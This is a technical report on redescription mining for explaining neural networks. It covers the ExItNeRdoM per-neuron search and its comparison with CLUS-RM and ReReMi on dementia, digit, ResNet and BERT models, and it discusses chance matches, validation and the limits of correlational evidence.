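Méger and colleagues concluded that the network's neurons capture the patterns, but they left open how far the patterns account for its decisions. They suggested using masking to find out. For pasture, this could mean replacing the high near-infrared values with typical ones, or fixing neuron 10 at a constant activation, and then counting how many labels change. The 2022 study did not include such a test. Its authors also asked whether the patterns could help explain the network's errors, and suggested trying longer neuron queries, queries that use "or", and later layers.

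The follow-up article, *Explaining the decisions and the functioning of a convolutional spatiotemporal land cover classifier*, appeared in the *ISPRS Journal of Photogrammetry and Remote Sensing* in 2024, with Enzo Pelous as first author. It uses the same Réunion images and again matches activations with patterns for each channel and class. According to its abstract, the resulting rules refine the attention weights and explain individual decisions as well as whole classes. On the earlier question about errors, the abstract reports that maps of the patterns can explain both correct and incorrect decisions.

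Such an explanation might show that a forest pixel mislabelled as pasture had the same near-infrared pattern and neuron activity as many real pastures. That would be a useful lead, but correctly labelled forest pixels could share both properties, so the analyst would need to check them too. The abstract of the 2024 article gives no figures for J, coverage or accuracy. It also mentions no masking test, so the evidence it describes is still only a correspondence between activations and patterns.

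## Describing hidden neurons one by one and in groups

Each of the 53 redescriptions of the land-cover network could mention at most four neurons, so together they could cover at most 212 of the 576 neurons that Méger and colleagues recorded. That is enough for an analyst who wants a few good descriptions of pasture or water, but not for looking up particular neurons, since most of them appear in no redescription.

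General redescription algorithms leave neurons out because they search for the best matches overall. Suppose a neuron matches a query on income and debt with a Jaccard index J of 0.70, and adding a second neuron raises J to 0.74. A greedy algorithm keeps the query with both neurons and drops the one with only the first, although the shorter query shows more clearly what the first neuron does. A tree-based algorithm may omit a neuron that is never the best available test.

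Mihelčić and Šmuc designed their multi-view version of CLUS-RM, the algorithm that alternates between trees on different views, to return a small, representative set of redescriptions. It may therefore leave out some neurons, even though it favours sets that use many different attributes. With ReReMi, an analyst could limit every query to one attribute, but would need a second run to find groups of neurons and could still compare only two views.

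ExItNeRdoM, the framework that Mihelčić and colleagues built for neural networks, instead runs a separate search for each neuron.

### The search for one neuron

The search begins by cutting the neuron's range of activations into bins of equal width. The width h comes from the Freedman–Diaconis rule, a standard formula for drawing histograms:

h = 2 × IQR / ∛n.

Here n is the number of cases, and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the interval containing the middle half of the values. Suppose a neuron in the loan model has activations from 0 to 3 over 1,000 applicants, with the middle half between 0.4 and 1.9. The IQR is 1.5 and the cube root of 1,000 is 10, so h is 0.3 and there are ten bins.

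Bins with equal counts would each hold 100 applicants. If only 30 applicants had activations above 2.7, the top bin would mix them with 70 others, and a rare class that strongly activates the neuron could go unnoticed. Bins of equal width keep those 30 separate. But equal-width bins can contain very few cases, so ExItNeRdoM can merge bins at the high end.

The formula fails when at least three-quarters of the cases have the same activation, because the IQR is then zero. This could easily happen with a neuron that outputs zero for most cases, and Mihelčić and colleagues don't explain how their program handles it.

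ExItNeRdoM then labels every applicant with the bin that contains their activation, and trains a predictive clustering tree to predict that label from another view, such as the loan data. A small random forest can supply additional rules. The tree treats the bins as unordered, so confusing the third bin with the fourth counts as much as confusing it with the tenth. Each node of the tree gives an input query. The program compares this query with each bin and keeps the pairs that meet the limits on J and the p-value.

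A single bin is often too narrow to match an input query well, so the program tries joining bins with "or" and accepts the result if J does not fall. Suppose an input query covers 200 applicants:

| Bin | Applicants in bin | Of these, covered by the input query | J after adding the bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 110 | 90 | 90/220 = 0.41 |
| 1.5 to 1.8 | 100 | 80 | 170/240 = 0.71 |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 90 | 10 | 180/320 = 0.56 |

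The program would accept the second bin and reject the third, leaving a range of 1.2 to 1.8. In general, adding a bin with m cases, of which the input query covers c, does not lower J if c/(m − c) is at least the current J. The second bin meets this condition because 80/20 = 4 is above the current J of 0.41, but the third does not because 10/80 = 0.13 is below the J of 0.71 at that point.

The printed algorithm filters the pairs before joining any bins. With a minimum J of 0.6, it would discard the first pair, at 0.41, before joining bins could raise its J to 0.71. A strict threshold makes it easier to miss a neuron whose useful range spans several bins.

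If there are more than two views, the program completes each pair by training trees on the remaining views, as in multi-view CLUS-RM. It then searches for groups of neurons, starting from the bins and the tree's queries and alternating between views. This search accepts a query from the neuron's layer only if the query includes the chosen neuron. To save time, it starts from one pair of views instead of every possible pair.

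The program returns two sets of redescriptions for every neuron, one where the neuron appears alone in its query and one where it appears with other neurons from the same layer. The searches are independent, so a server can run many of them at once.

### Neurons in the dementia network

Mihelčić and colleagues applied this search to the 24 neurons in the penultimate layer of a network trained on the Alzheimer's data, using the 275 people held out for testing. The simplest result, described at the beginning of this report, matches an activation of 0 to 0.485 in neuron 9 with a clinical dementia score of 1 to 10 (J = 0.828). Both conditions hold for 125 people, whereas about 69 would be expected if the conditions were unrelated.

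The odd-looking limit of 0.485 probably comes from the bins. If this range is a single bin, the formula implies an IQR of about 1.6. In another redescription, a range for neuron 9 has an upper end of 3.3, which would make about seven bins.

The same layer produced these further examples:

| Neuron query | Query on clinical measures | People | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 9 from 1.32 to 3.3 | Dementia score 0, and memory rating from 1 to 1.6 | 72 | 0.78 |
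| Neuron 21 from 1.4 to 3.1, and neuron 2 from 5.25 to 13.97 | Dementia score from 4 to 10 | 24 | 0.86 |
| Neuron 4 from 0 to 0.55, and neuron 0 from 1.5 to 13.4 | Dementia score from 2.5 to 10 | 43 | 0.74 |
| Neuron 21 from 0 to 1.6, neuron 20 at 0, neuron 4 from 1.26 to 3.76, and neuron 2 from 0 to 2.7 | Dementia score from 0 to 0.5 | 119 | 0.60 |

Neuron 9 is highly active for people without symptoms and nearly inactive for people with them. Neuron 21 shows the opposite pattern. The diagnoses are consistent with these patterns. Among the people in the training data who satisfy the high-activity queries for neurons 21 and 2 and have the matching dementia score, 63 have Alzheimer's disease and four have late impairment. The corresponding group for high activity in neuron 9 consists of 94 people with normal cognition and 28 with a memory concern.

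A scatter plot of neuron 9 against the dementia score would show this relationship in more detail than two ranges can. The search is useful because it finds the pairs worth plotting. With 24 neurons and 33 clinical measures, there are 792 possible plots, before counting combinations.

Combinations are harder to interpret. In the 12-person redescription mentioned earlier (J = 0.75), three neurons match five clinical measures:

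- **Neurons:** neuron 23 from 0.98 to 1.41, neuron 8 from 1.14 to 2.32, and neuron 21 from 0.74 to 1.61
- **Clinical measures:** a rating of everyday organisation from 1 to 2.5, a word-learning score from 23 to 55, an ADAS13 score from 15 to 23, a brain glucose measurement from 4.84 to 6.43, and a score for difficulty with daily tasks from 2 to 9

Of the 16 people who satisfy at least one of the two queries, one has Alzheimer's disease, seven have late impairment and eight have early impairment. Mihelčić and colleagues conclude that these neurons, at these activations, are mainly involved in detecting early and late impairment.

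That is a reasonable guess, but the group is very small compared with the 275 people in the table. Other people with early or late impairment must have activations outside these ranges, or clinical scores outside the five listed. The redescription also doesn't show how much each neuron contributes. The range for neuron 21 almost completely overlaps its range in the query for mostly healthy people, so much of the exclusion of those people must come from the other two neurons or from the combination.

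### How many neurons get a description

Mihelčić and colleagues compared ExItNeRdoM with ReReMi and multi-view CLUS-RM in seven experiments, which matched a network's neurons either with readable data or with neurons in another network. They counted a neuron as described if it appeared in at least one redescription that had a J of 0.3 or more and met their usual limits on p-value and support.

Two experiments used BERT, a language model from 2018, which the researchers had further trained to sort news articles into four topics. The first matched BERT's neurons with word weights. Each of 960 common words had a column with one weight per article, which was higher if the word was frequent in that article and rare in others. The second matched BERT with a smaller version, BERT-mini. The experiment with four networks used ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained four times from different random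 starting weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Experiment | Neurons | Described singly by ExItNeRdoM | By CLUS-RM | By ReReMi | Mean J, ExItNeRdoM | Mean J, CLUS-RM | Mean J, ReReMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and word weights | 768 | 612 | 5 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.71 | none found |
| Digit network and pixels | 100 | 99 | 11 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.77 | none found |
| Dementia network and clinical data | 24 | 18 | 4 | 9 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
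| Breast cancer network and cell measurements | 64 | 51 | 4 | 9 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| BERT and BERT-mini | 1,024 | 1,020 | 16 | 427 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Three digit networks | 768 | 681 | 18 | not applicable | 0.48 | 0.78 | not applicable |
| Four ResNets | 2,048 | 1,438 | 4 | not applicable | 0.39 | 0.58 | not applicable |

ExItNeRdoM described far more neurons individually in every experiment. It also described more in groups, including 749 of BERT's 768 neurons in the word experiment, compared with 76 for CLUS-RM. ReReMi found no redescriptions in the word and pixel experiments, and the preprint doesn't explain why.

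Part of the gap comes from the size of the output. ExItNeRdoM returned 184,380 redescriptions of the four ResNets, while CLUS-RM returned exactly 300. CLUS-RM also returned exactly 500 or 1,000 in three other experiments, which suggests that it had reached a limit. Each redescription has one query for each of the four networks, so 300 redescriptions could describe at most 1,200 neurons individually, fewer than the 1,438 that ExItNeRdoM described.

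In the word experiment, a limit on output cannot explain why CLUS-RM described only 76 neurons in groups. It returned 604 redescriptions, a number that doesn't look like a cap, and evidently described the same neurons many times. In the breast cancer experiment, the researchers noticed that both older algorithms produced many nearly identical redescriptions.

The older algorithms often had a higher mean J because they keep only their best matches. ExItNeRdoM also reports the best match it can find for difficult neurons, which lowers its average. It still found more close matches in total. In the dementia experiment, 81 of its 295 redescriptions had a J of at least 0.7, compared with all 29 of ReReMi's. For the ResNets, only 1,901 of the 184,380 redescriptions reached 0.7, or about 1%.

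A high coverage figure can include uninformative descriptions. In the pixel experiment, ExItNeRdoM described 99 of 100 neurons with a mean J of 0.78, but the descriptions were ranges of pixel brightness, from which a person would learn little. Some of these matches could also be little better than chance. Two queries that each cover 85% of the experiment's 10,000 images would pass the p-value test with a J of 0.76 if they shared about 7,330 images, only about 100 more than unrelated queries would be expected to share. The preprint doesn't report how many cases the redescriptions typically cover, so the averages in the table don't rule this out.

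Mihelčić and colleagues acknowledge that all three algorithms produce many queries with very wide activation ranges, which reveal little about a neuron's role. They consider the single-neuron sets more specific because these start from narrow bins. They also expect single neurons to be hard to describe in image networks, where a shape may occur in only a few images or activate only a combination of neurons.

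Six of the 24 dementia neurons had no single description. They may respond to something the clinical measures don't capture, or their activations may be nearly constant. The binning or the tree search could also have missed a match.

### A description built from web code

One redescription from the word experiment shows that readable queries can mislead. Its word query requires a weight of 0.08 to 0.14 for "aspx", 0.08 to 0.13 for "target" and 0 to 0.08 for "wednesday". Its neuron query consists of two alternatives joined by "or", each specifying ranges for three BERT neurons. Both queries hold for 57 of the 7,060 articles, with a J of 0.88. In the training data, 856 articles satisfy both queries, and all of them are about business.

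Mihelčić and colleagues consider these words a reasonable fit for business news and suggest that "target" might refer to deadlines or goals. But "aspx" is a web page format, as they note, and both "aspx" and "target" are common in the code of web links. The articles probably contain leftover link code, perhaps from links to share prices. If so, these neurons' activations fall in the listed ranges for articles with this formatting fault.

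Discovering this would be valuable, since a classifier that relies on leftover code could fail on clean text. A reader can discover it only by looking at the articles. The code could also occur mostly in articles from one news agency, and the neurons could be responding to that agency's style.

### Running time

Every neuron needs its own search, so the total time grows with the number of neurons. Each search also takes longer when the views contain more columns. For views of equal width, the formula that Mihelčić and colleagues derive simplifies to

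time ∝ (N/T) × V × (w − 1) × n log² n,

where N is the number of neurons to describe, T the number of searches the computer can run at once, V the number of columns in each view, w the number of views and n the number of cases. (This leaves out smaller terms.) Doubling the width of every layer doubles both N and V, which makes the search take four times as long.

In small tests, the measured times roughly followed the formula. For two networks with 30 neurons each, the time grew linearly between 1,000 and 3,500 images and faster after that. With 500 images and up to 250 neurons in each network, the time grew at most quadratically with the number of neurons.

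The formula assumes a limit on how many candidates the program stores, and this limit strongly affects the running time. The researchers stored up to 30,000 candidates when comparing two or three networks, but at most 3,000 when comparing four, so their running times for three and four networks are not directly comparable.

ExItNeRdoM's longest experiment, with the four ResNets and 5,000 images, took 14 days on a 48-core server running 30 searches at once. Most neurons took no more than a few days, but a few difficult ones took much longer. CLUS-RM took 16 days on the same data but ran a single search, so ExItNeRdoM used up to 26 times as much computation. Mihelčić and colleagues estimate that shallower trees and fewer random restarts would make ExItNeRdoM at least five times faster.

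Wider networks would take much longer. If each of the four layers had 4,096 neurons instead of 512, N and V would both be eight times larger, and the same server would need about two and a half years. For very large models, the researchers suggest describing only a small set of neurons. This reduces N, but each search still covers every column in the other views unless the analyst limits those too.

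### Comparing networks

Two networks that perform the same task can store similar information in different neurons, so researchers usually compare whole layers rather than matching neuron 9 in one network with neuron 9 in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether pairs of cases that produce similar activations in one layer also do so in the other. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each layer to its main patterns of variation, then measures how strongly the best-matching combinations of these patterns correlate.

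Mihelčić and colleagues tested whether the number of neurons that ExItNeRdoM can describe reflects how similar two networks are. For each of three datasets (dementia, breast cancer and CIFAR-10), they split 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights into ten pairs. They compared the penultimate layers of each pair before and after training. The results labelled "random" are for the untrained networks, whose accuracy was near chance level in most cases. The queries could use only "and", and the minimum J was 0.8.

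The trained pairs had significantly more described neurons on all three datasets, whether the researchers counted single neurons, groups or both. All nine Mann–Whitney U tests gave p-values close to 9 × 10⁻⁵, which is about what the test gives when all ten trained pairs score higher than all ten untrained pairs. The preprint doesn't give the counts, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Training on the same labels could produce these matches in more than one way. In a breast cancer network, many neurons may become active for malignant tumours and inactive for benign ones. Two such networks would have many matching neurons even if one relied on the size of the cell nuclei and the other on their texture. Comparing networks trained for different tasks on the same cases would be a harder test, because the matches could not come from shared labels.

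The researchers also calculated rank correlations between the number of singly described neurons and the CKA and SVCCA scores. Eight of the nine correlations were significant, with p-values from 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, and the exception was CKA on CIFAR-10, with a p-value of 0.16. They mention "only 10 measurements" but don't state which pairs these were or give the correlation values.

The choice of pairs makes a large difference. If the test used only the ten trained pairs, the significant correlations must have been about 0.9 or higher, which would be remarkably strong for networks that differ only in their starting weights. If it combined trained and untrained pairs, the difference between the two groups could produce most of the correlation. If two measures both score all ten trained pairs above all ten untrained ones but are otherwise unrelated, the expected rank correlation is about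 0.75, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. The test would then show that both measures distinguish trained networks from untrained ones, but not that they agree on which trained networks are most alike.

### Matching neurons across three and four networks

The three digit networks have different numbers of layers, but each has 256 neurons in its penultimate layer. The redescription of them from the beginning of this report has these queries:

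- **Network 1:** neuron 178 from 0.98 to 4.50, and neuron 246 from −1.15 to 4.11
- **Network 2:** not neuron 98 from −6.20 to 1.49
- **Network 3:** neuron 131 from −1.16 to 3.59, and neuron 114 from 1.30 to 3.93

Both queries hold for 784 images and J is 0.612, so at least one query holds for 784/0.612 ≈ 1,281 images. The other 497 images (1,281 − 784) are exceptions, where only one query holds. Mihelčić and colleagues report about 304 exceptions, probably because they multiplied 784 by 1 − 0.612, but J is a share of the 1,281 images.

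Another redescription of the same networks has queries that match much more closely. All three queries hold for 1,101 images, with a J of 0.97, and about 34 other images satisfy only one or two of them. In the training data, 6,382 of the 6,384 images that satisfy all three show the digit 1, and the other two show an 8. The query for network 1 has a single condition, that the activation of neuron 140 is above 0.4. The query for network 2 gives ranges for five neurons, and the query for network 3 has ten ranges split across three alternatives.

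The ResNets show a similar pattern. One redescription covers almost only cars. Its queries use three neurons in the first network, one in the second, and two each in the third and fourth. All four queries hold for 762 images, but J is 0.59, so around 530 other images satisfy some but not all of the queries.

(These counts are too high for the 5,000 test images that the researchers report using. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, including 1,000 of cars, so a random half would contain only about 500. They probably counted the examples on the full test set.)

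Mihelčić and colleagues write that the match for the digit 1 "proves" that the three sets of neurons have identical functions, but it shows only that the neurons single out nearly the same images. One network could do this by detecting a vertical stroke and another by detecting the absence of curves, and the two would agree on almost every handwritten 1. Images with both a vertical stroke and a small curve might reveal the difference, but only if the test set contained enough of them to affect J.

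The researchers propose several uses for these comparisons, such as finding which neurons in a small model have taken over a function from the larger model it was trained to imitate. They also suggest comparing a network before and after further training on a new task. They don't test either use, although the experiment with BERT and BERT-mini comes close to the first.

### Language models and publication status

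Many language models produce a separate set of activations for each word or part of a word, so a long article yields more numbers than a short one. ExItNeRdoM needs the same columns for every case. For BERT, Mihelčić and colleagues recorded activations at special markers at the start and end of each text. These activations summarise the whole article in a fixed number of columns. Someone interested in individual words could make each word a case, but the table would be much larger and words from the same article would not be independent.

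They expect that their method could also handle models that generate text, with running times comparable to the models' training times. They tested it only on models up to BERT, whose penultimate layer has 768 neurons.

Mihelčić and colleagues posted the preprint on 2 January 2025, and its record from that month lists no journal version. According to a note in the supplement, it was submitted to the journal *Neurocomputing*. A later paper, *Hashing for Fast Pattern Set Selection* (2025), treats redescription mining as one of several tasks that require choosing a good set of patterns. It doesn't deal with neural networks, but faster selection would still be useful to anyone working with the 317,284 redescriptions that ExItNeRdoM produced for BERT and BERT-mini.

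## Choosing among thousands of results and checking them on new cases

Matching BERT with BERT-mini produced 317,284 redescriptions, or about 310 for each of the 1,024 neurons. Reading them all at ten seconds each would take almost 900 hours, and many would be repetitive. The settings that Mihelčić and colleagues list for ExItNeRdoM forbid two redescriptions of exactly the same cases but allow two whose cases differ by only one.

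### Near-duplicates

Related columns can often stand in for one another, which produces redescriptions that look different but cover almost the same cases. In their 2016 framework for building sets of redescriptions, Mihelčić and colleagues give an example from the European mammal data:

| Climate query | Animal query | Locations | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| November minimum from −9.5 to 0.9 °C, and July maximum from 9.7 to 13.4 °C | Wood mouse and Arctic fox, but not mountain hare | 57 | 0.83 |
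| February average from −5.5 to 2.2 °C, and September maximum from 6.4 to 10.6 °C | Wood mouse and Arctic fox, but not Norway lemming | 58 | 0.87 |

All 57 locations in the first row are among the 58 in the second, so the Jaccard index between the two supports is 57/58 = 0.98. The two redescriptions use eight attributes in total but share only the wood mouse and the Arctic fox, so the index between their attribute sets is much lower, at 2/8 = 0.25.

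Neural networks add more repetition. Several neurons may rise and fall together, and near-identical queries can differ in whether a range ends at 0.78 or 0.79. ExItNeRdoM also searches separately for each neuron, so a query that combines three neurons can appear in the results for all three.

A simple remedy is to sort the redescriptions by J, keep the best one, and drop any later one whose cases are mostly covered already. This would remove the 57-location redescription above, so the reader wouldn't learn that November and July temperatures describe these places almost as well as February and September ones. CARTwheels instead limits repetition during the search by capping how often a column or label can appear in the results.

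CLUS-RM can also merge two redescriptions when one's support lies inside the other's. It joins their climate queries with "and", and does the same with their animal queries. All 57 locations satisfy the four original queries, so the merged redescription still covers them. The added conditions can only remove exceptions, so J stays at 0.83 or rises. But the merged queries are longer, with four temperature ranges and four animals.

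### Scoring a set

The 2016 framework builds a small set by adding one redescription at a time. After the first, it always adds the redescription R with the lowest score:

score(R) = w₀(1 − J(R)) + w₁[(k/n)·P(R) + (1 − k/n)·|supp(R)|/|E|] + w₂·C(R) + w₃·A(R) + w₄·L(R)

Here k is the number of redescriptions already chosen, n is the number wanted, and E is the set of all cases. The other terms are:

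- P(R) = 1 + log₁₀(p)/17, where p is the p-value of R, or 0 if p is below 10⁻¹⁷
- C(R), the highest Jaccard index between R's support and the support of any redescription already chosen
- A(R), the same comparison for the sets of attributes
- L(R), the number of attributes in the queries, counting repeats, divided by 20 and capped at 1

The user sets the weights w₀ to w₄, which normally add up to 1. As the set grows, the term in square brackets shifts from favouring small groups to favouring low p-values. For the first choice, the framework has nothing to compare R with, so it uses scores that favour rarely described cases and rarely used attributes.

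Suppose the set already contains the 58-location redescription and should grow to 50 redescriptions. One candidate is its near-duplicate with 57 locations. The other is a hypothetical redescription of 57 different locations, which has a J of only 0.70 but shares no attributes with the first. Both candidates use five attributes and have p-values below 10⁻¹⁷.

| Candidate | Score with all weights 0.2 | Score with 0.6 on J, 0.2 on the p-value and support term, 0.2 on length |
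|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate, J = 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| New locations, J = 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.23 |

Equal weights select the redescription that covers new locations, while the accuracy-heavy weights select the near-duplicate. Mihelčić and colleagues tested both settings on 7,413 redescriptions of the mammal data. With equal weights, a set of 50 redescriptions covered 98% of the locations and had a higher average J than the full collection. The accuracy-heavy weights gave more accurate but more repetitive sets.

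Although the 2025 settings for ExItNeRdoM are close to equal weights, the program selects redescriptions separately for each neuron. It can therefore limit repetition within the results for neuron 9, but it doesn't check whether neuron 21 has almost the same ones.

ExplaiNN, a related method described in *What's in the Box?*, looks for one-way rules between groups of neurons in different layers. It evaluates the set of rules as a whole using the minimum description length principle, under which the best set gives the shortest total description of the rules and the activation data together. A near-duplicate rule lengthens the list but barely shortens the description of the data, so ExplaiNN leaves it out.

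An analyst can also keep the full collection and browse it. Siren, a program by Galbrun and Miettinen, runs ReReMi, SplitT and LayeredT, and can filter out redundant results. InterSet, by Mihelčić and Šmuc, groups related redescriptions and lets the user filter them by several criteria at once, then examine individual ones. Browsing makes it easy to find redescriptions of a particular neuron or patient, but an analyst who keeps looking until a redescription seems meaningful may pick one that arose by chance.

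### Matches by chance

The p-value described earlier applies to one pair of queries chosen in advance. At a threshold of 0.01, testing 10,000 unrelated pairs would yield about 100 false matches. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable overall error rate by the number of tests, so keeping the probability of any false match at or below 5% would require a threshold of 0.05/10,000 = 0.000005 for each pair.

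The number of tests is the number of pairs the search compared, not the number it returned. A single round of CLUS-RM can compare 250,000 pairs, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0000002. Setting a minimum J also removes many chance matches, but not all. For example, among 275 people, two queries that cover 21 and 22 people and share 10 of them have a J of 0.30 and a p-value of about 0.00001. This pair would pass the limits in the dementia experiment but fail a Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests.

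Strong matches remain significant under much stricter corrections. The 12-person redescription of the dementia network has a p-value of 7.85 × 10⁻¹³, low enough to stay significant after correcting for about 64 billion tests. However, this p-value assumes that the ranges were fixed before anyone saw the data, but the search chose them to fit the data.

Suppose, for example, that an income query covers three of ten applicants, and a neuron's activations have nothing to do with income. There are 120 possible groups of three, so the probability that the three highest activations belong to exactly those applicants is 1/120 = 0.008. The hypergeometric version of the test gives the same p-value, which passes the 0.01 threshold. But the search can use any range of activations, so it can select any of eight groups of three consecutive applicants when they are ranked by activation. The probability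 that one of these groups matches the income query exactly is 8/120 = 0.067. With 24 such neurons, all independent of one another, the probability of at least one exact match is 1 − (14/15)²⁴ = 0.81, but the test would still give that match a p-value of 0.008.

A Bonferroni correction could account for this only by counting every range the search might have chosen. A real table has an enormous number of such ranges, and because most of them overlap heavily, the correction would be far too strict.

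Permuting the rows gives a fairer baseline. The analyst shuffles whole rows within each view, so that one applicant's inputs end up beside another applicant's activations. Unlike the shuffle that starts CLUS-RM, which scrambles every column separately, this preserves the relationships within each view and breaks only those between views. The analyst then reruns the whole search, including the choice of ranges, and records the best J or the number of redescriptions found. Repeating this many times shows what the search finds by chance. In the ten-applicant example, about 81% of the permuted tables would contain an exact match, so finding one in the real table would be weak evidence of a real relationship. For satellite images, the analyst would need to move whole blocks of pixels, because neighbouring pixels are not independent.

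ExItNeRdoM took 14 days to compare the four ResNets, so 100 permutations would take almost four years on the same server. Running that many is feasible for small networks. In the timing tests that compared two networks with 30 neurons each on up to 5,000 images, every run took less than an hour, so 100 permutations would take a few days at most.

In the 2025 preprint, Mihelčić and colleagues apply a significance threshold of 0.01 to each redescription. They describe no correction for multiple tests and no permutation of rows. The 2022 land-cover study used a threshold of 0.05, which on its own would admit about five times as many chance matches. The preprint's "randomization tests" compare trained networks with untrained ones. Two untrained networks still compute their activations from the same inputs, so some of their neurons may be related because, for example, they respond to the overall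 brightness of an image. The comparison therefore doesn't show how many matches the search would find between unrelated views.

### Recomputing J on other cases

To validate a redescription, the analyst keeps both queries unchanged, including the endpoints of every range, and recomputes the support and J on cases the search never used. If the match was due to chance, J should fall to roughly the value expected for unrelated queries. J should fall by less if the match is real but its ranges fit the original cases too closely.

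Mihelčić and colleagues mine the data held out for testing the network and use the network's training data for validation. These are some of their results:

| Redescription | J on test data | Support | J on training data | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 9 highly active, dementia score 0 and good memory rating | 0.78 | 72 | 0.63 | 122 |
| Neurons 21 and 2 highly active, dementia score 4 to 10 | 0.86 | 24 | 0.75 | 67 |
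| Four neurons, dementia score 0 to 0.5 | 0.60 | 119 | 0.67 | 215 |
| Three digit networks, digit 1 | 0.97 | 1,101 | 0.95 | 6,384 |
| BERT neurons, "aspx" and "target" | 0.88 | 57 | 0.64 | 856 |
| Four ResNets, cars | 0.59 | 762 | 0.67 | 3,670 |
| Four ResNets, trucks | 0.63 | 664 | 0.60 | 3,240 |

The match for the digit 1 holds up almost perfectly, but the one for "aspx" and "target" gets much worse. It has about 8 exceptions among 65 test articles and about 480 among 1,340 training articles. Sampling variation is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. The search may have chosen ranges that fitted those 65 articles too closely.

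With this arrangement, the search describes how the network behaves on cases it was not trained on, which is usually what people want to know. The larger training set also gives a more precise J and shows more clearly which classes each redescription covers.

But the network was fitted to the training cases, so its activations may be different for new ones. The ResNets labelled 87–88% of the test photographs correctly. If they did much better on the training photographs, as image classifiers often do, the activations for different classes would be further apart on those photographs, which could explain why J rises for cars. A change in J could therefore come from the redescription, the network's training, or both. A high J on the training data shows that the match isn't limited to the test cases, but it doesn't predict J on new cases.

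Splitting the data into separate parts for training the network, mining and validation would avoid this. The image experiments had enough data. The preprint reports mining 5,000 images in the comparisons of several digit networks and ResNets, and each test set has 10,000, so the other 5,000 could have been used for validation. A split would do more harm in the dementia test set, which has only 275 people, because a group of 12 would leave about six in each half, below the minimum support of 10.

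The training scores in the table are also selective, because Mihelčić and colleagues chose these examples partly for having a J above 0.6 on the training data. They also required the support to include at most half the cases and capped its entropy, which measures how evenly the support is divided among the classes. The looser cap was 90% of the highest entropy measured, and the stricter one was 50%.

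| Experiment | Redescriptions found | Passing the looser filter | Passing the stricter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia network and clinical data | 295 | 38 | 4 |
| Three digit networks | 100,043 | 24,490 | 11,365 |
| Four ResNets | 184,380 | 8,869 | 3,337 |
| BERT and word weights | 18,235 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 18,235 redescriptions in the last row, 15,454 had a J of at least 0.7 on the test articles. Yet all but two either covered more than half the articles, covered a nearly even mix of topics, or had a J of 0.6 or less on the training articles. The preprint doesn't report how many failed for each reason. The two that passed both use groups of neurons, so none of the descriptions of 612 single BERT neurons passed. They are also near-duplicates, since both rely on "aspx" and "target" and every article that satisfies the first one's word query also satisfies the second's.

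### Whether the same results come back

A redescription can pass validation even if a second search would not have found it. Search results can change with the sample of cases, the random choices in the search, and the network's random starting weights.

J is a share of the cases that satisfy at least one query, so the usual confidence interval for a proportion roughly shows how much J would vary from sample to sample. For the 12-person redescription, J is 12/16, with a 95% interval from about 0.51 to 0.90. For neuron 9 at low activity, J is 125/151, with an interval from 0.76 to 0.88. Both intervals assume the redescription was fixed in advance, so they are too optimistic when the search picked it for its high J. A more thorough check would draw new samples from the table with replacement, rerun the search on each, and count how often a redescription with nearly the same support appears.

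Missing values can also make a high J unreliable. The 2016 framework measures this by filling the gaps to make J as high as possible, then as low as possible, and taking the difference. For a table of countries, Mihelčić and colleagues report three redescriptions that all have a J of 1 when calculated in their usual way. In the worst case, one stays at 1, while the others fall to 0.88 and 0.45.

There is little published evidence on how random choices in the search affect the results. *Fast Redescription Mining Using Locality-Sensitive Hashing* (2024) tests a faster algorithm that uses randomized hashing to find similar columns without comparing every pair. On a mammal dataset, it returned an average of 10.6 to 32.4 redescriptions over five runs, depending on the hashing settings, while ReReMi returned 71. These averages don't show how much the runs differed or whether they found the same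 redescriptions.

Mihelčić and colleagues repeated each of their timing experiments ten times because ExItNeRdoM's random forest chooses attributes at random. The running times varied little, but they don't report how much the redescriptions varied.

Neuron numbers don't carry over when a network is retrained from different starting weights, so an analyst would have to compare the supports, for example by checking whether any neuron in the new network is nearly inactive for the same 125 patients. The ResNet comparison does something similar for four networks. The clinical descriptions of the dementia neurons come from a single network. Mihelčić and colleagues trained 20 others on the same data but don't report whether any has a neuron that matches the dementia score as neuron 9 does.

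## What a match shows about why the model predicts as it does

Suppose each of the 20 other dementia networks had a neuron that is nearly inactive for patients with a dementia score of 1 or more. The match would be reproducible, but it would not show that any of these networks' predictions depend on that neuron or on the dementia score. The predictions could depend instead on other neurons that respond to memory tests, on which the same patients tend to do badly.

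An analyst who finds a match between an input query and a predicted label might make any of three claims:

- The query and the label coincide for the cases in the table.
- They would also coincide for other cases.
- The model uses what the query names, so changing it would change the label.

The Jaccard index J measures how closely the sets of cases that fit the two descriptions overlap in the table. Recomputing J on new cases shows whether the match extends to them, at least if they come from the same source. Both calculations rely only on observations of the model. Learning what the model uses to make its predictions requires changing an input or an activation, or finding cases where two possible explanations predict different labels.

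The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out in 1951 that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to exactly the same animals, although the terms differ in meaning. Suppose a device lights up when it detects a heartbeat. If every animal with a heart has kidneys and vice versa, then "the light is on" and "the animal has kidneys" have a J of 1, even though the device cannot detect kidneys. Testing more ordinary animals would never reveal this, but testing an animal whose kidneys had just been removed would, because the light would still come on.

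### A model that reads one attribute

Suppose a loan model rejects applicants if and only if they missed a payment in the past year. Of 1,000 applicants, 300 missed one. The table also shows that 300 applicants paid a penalty fee, of whom 290 had missed a payment and the other 10 had gone overdrawn. The bank waived the fee for the remaining 10 applicants who missed a payment.

| Input query | Rejected applicants covered | Accepted applicants covered | J with "reject" | Labels that change if we switch only this column |
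|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 300 | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Paid a penalty fee | 290 | 10 | 290/310 = 0.94 | 0 |

A search would report both matches, since each passes any of the thresholds described so far. The overlap expected by chance is only 90 applicants. But the model would still reject someone who persuaded the bank to refund the fee, because that column is not one of its inputs.

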